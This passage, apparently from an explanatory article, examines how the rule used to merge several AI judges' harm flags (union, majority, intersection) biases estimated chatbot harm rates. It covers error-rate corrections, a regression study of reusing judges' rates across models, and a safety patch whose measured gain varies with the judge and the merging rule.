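Majority vote gives the estimate closest to the true harm rate if the labelers' errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, intersection comes closest because the false alarms they share offset the harmful items it misses. This offset is a coincidence and would not hold at a different base rate.

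A developer who knows the rule's error rates can undo the bias. The reported rate is *f* + *h*(*r* − *f*), where *h* is now the true harm rate. Solving for *h* gives

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

For union with independent errors, this is (0.160 − 0.143)/(0.992 − 0.143) = 0.02, as it should be.

The error rates used to correct a reported harm rate must be measured on the merged labels. Suppose a developer instead multiplies the individual labelers' rates, which assumes their errors are independent, when the errors have a correlation of 0.4. The correction then turns union's reported 11.5 percent into an estimated true rate of −3.3 percent, and intersection's 2.5 percent into 4.9 percent.

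Even correctly measured rates can give poor estimates. When harm is rare, each percentage point of error in *f* moves the result by about 1/(*r* − *f*) points. That is 1.2 points for this union, but 10 points for a rule that catches 30 percent of harmful answers and flags 20 percent of harmless ones. Suppose people label a random sample of 1,000 answers, 20 of them harmful, and the developer measures each rule's rates on it. With independent errors, the 95 percent confidence intervals for those rates lead to these corrected harm rates:

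| Rule | If only the false-positive rate is uncertain | If only recall is uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Union | −0.8% to 4.3% | 2.0% to 2.4% |
| Majority | 1.2% to 2.4% | 1.8% to 2.6% |
| Intersection | 1.3% to 2.0% | 1.5% to 3.4% |

Union's corrected rate is found by subtracting one large number from another, so a small error in the false-positive rate can make the result negative. Intersection's corrected rate is most vulnerable to error in recall, which the developer has to estimate from only 20 harmful answers.

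Without any panel, the 1,000 human labels also give an estimate of 2 percent (20 harmful answers), with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1 percent, so the correction adds little for a single chatbot. It is more useful when the developer measures the error rates once and reuses them for many chatbots, which works only if the rates stay the same across chatbots.

### Reusing error rates across models

Jain and colleagues built their regression on that assumption. They recorded the share of comments that each of the 14 judges approved from each of 14 models that wrote feedback on student programs. The formula above, with approvals in place of flags, predicts each share from the model's true share of valid comments and the judge's two rates. The regression has 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. It finds the values that fit best, with a penalty for departing from human labels where those exist. The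 penalty is heaviest for the judges' rates of catching invalid comments, where these judges were weakest.

Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Approvals alone can't determine how good the feedback is, because good feedback with competent judges and worse feedback with more lenient judges can produce the same approval shares. Human labels for one model's comments reduced the error to about that of the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

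The last figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. People had checked only six models, so using five left one to test on. The 1.2 points are an average over the six possible choices, and the worst case may be larger. The six models were also much alike, with between 86.5 and 95.4 percent valid comments. Without any judges, guessing that each model equals the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression still roughly halves that error, but checking the five models that did not already have human labels took an estimated 200 hours.

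Jain and colleagues call fixed rates a strong assumption and note that a judge's ability to spot a bad comment could depend on the kind of mistake or on the model that made it. This assumption could fail badly in safety labeling. In the earlier example of a chatbot that often warns people about dangerous doses, a labeler flags 9.4 percent of answers. Correcting for the usual false-positive rate of 5 percent gives a harm rate of 5.9 percent, almost three times the true 2 percent.

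### One safety patch, three judges

Developers often care more about whether a change lowered the harm rate than about the rate itself. Han and Takahashi tested a patch called the Safety Direction Adapter, a small edit to a model's weights meant to restore refusals that later training had weakened. They scored answers to harmful prompts before and after the patch by majority vote of three judges. All three judges agreed on 22.4 percent of the items, less than the 25 percent expected from three coin flips.

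Han and Takahashi also scored the stored answers with each judge alone. The table gives the change in the safety score, in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning safer:

| Patched models | Majority | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Based on Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Based on Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
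| Based on Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

In three of the four groups, at least one judge's result has the opposite sign from the majority. The single-judge figures leave out three of the models. This may explain the tiny negative values in the first row, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 22 points.

A judge that does better than chance gets the direction of a change right if its error rates stay the same, as with rankings of chatbots. So when two judges show large changes in opposite directions, either one of them does worse than chance or the patch changed its error rates. A patch could easily do that by changing the style of the answers. Han and Takahashi found answers that open like a refusal but that the majority counted as compliance, and others whose label flipped although the opening barely changed.

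The rule for merging labels matters as much as the choice of judge. Taking the intersection of the harm flags, so that an answer counts as safe if any judge labels it safe, raises the gain from 8.5 to 26.6 points in the first group and from 3.5 to 23.4 in the second. The same rule makes the gain smaller in the two groups of larger models. Keeping only the items on which all judges agree turns the last group's gain of 5.6 points into a loss of 0.7. There are no human labels to show which figure is most accurate, and Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the gains as rough.

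If a team publishes the harm rate under only one rule, readers can't see how much the rate depends on that choice. Without any extra labeling, the team can also publish how many answers from each chatbot or model version got zero, one, two and three flags, along with each judge's total. Readers can then work out the rate under union, majority and intersection and see whether a comparison holds under all three. If the difference changes sign between rules, the team should have people label a sample of answers from both versions before it claims an improvement.

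In the running example with a correlation of 0.4, all three rules give a rate above the true one, so the spread between them isn't a margin of error.
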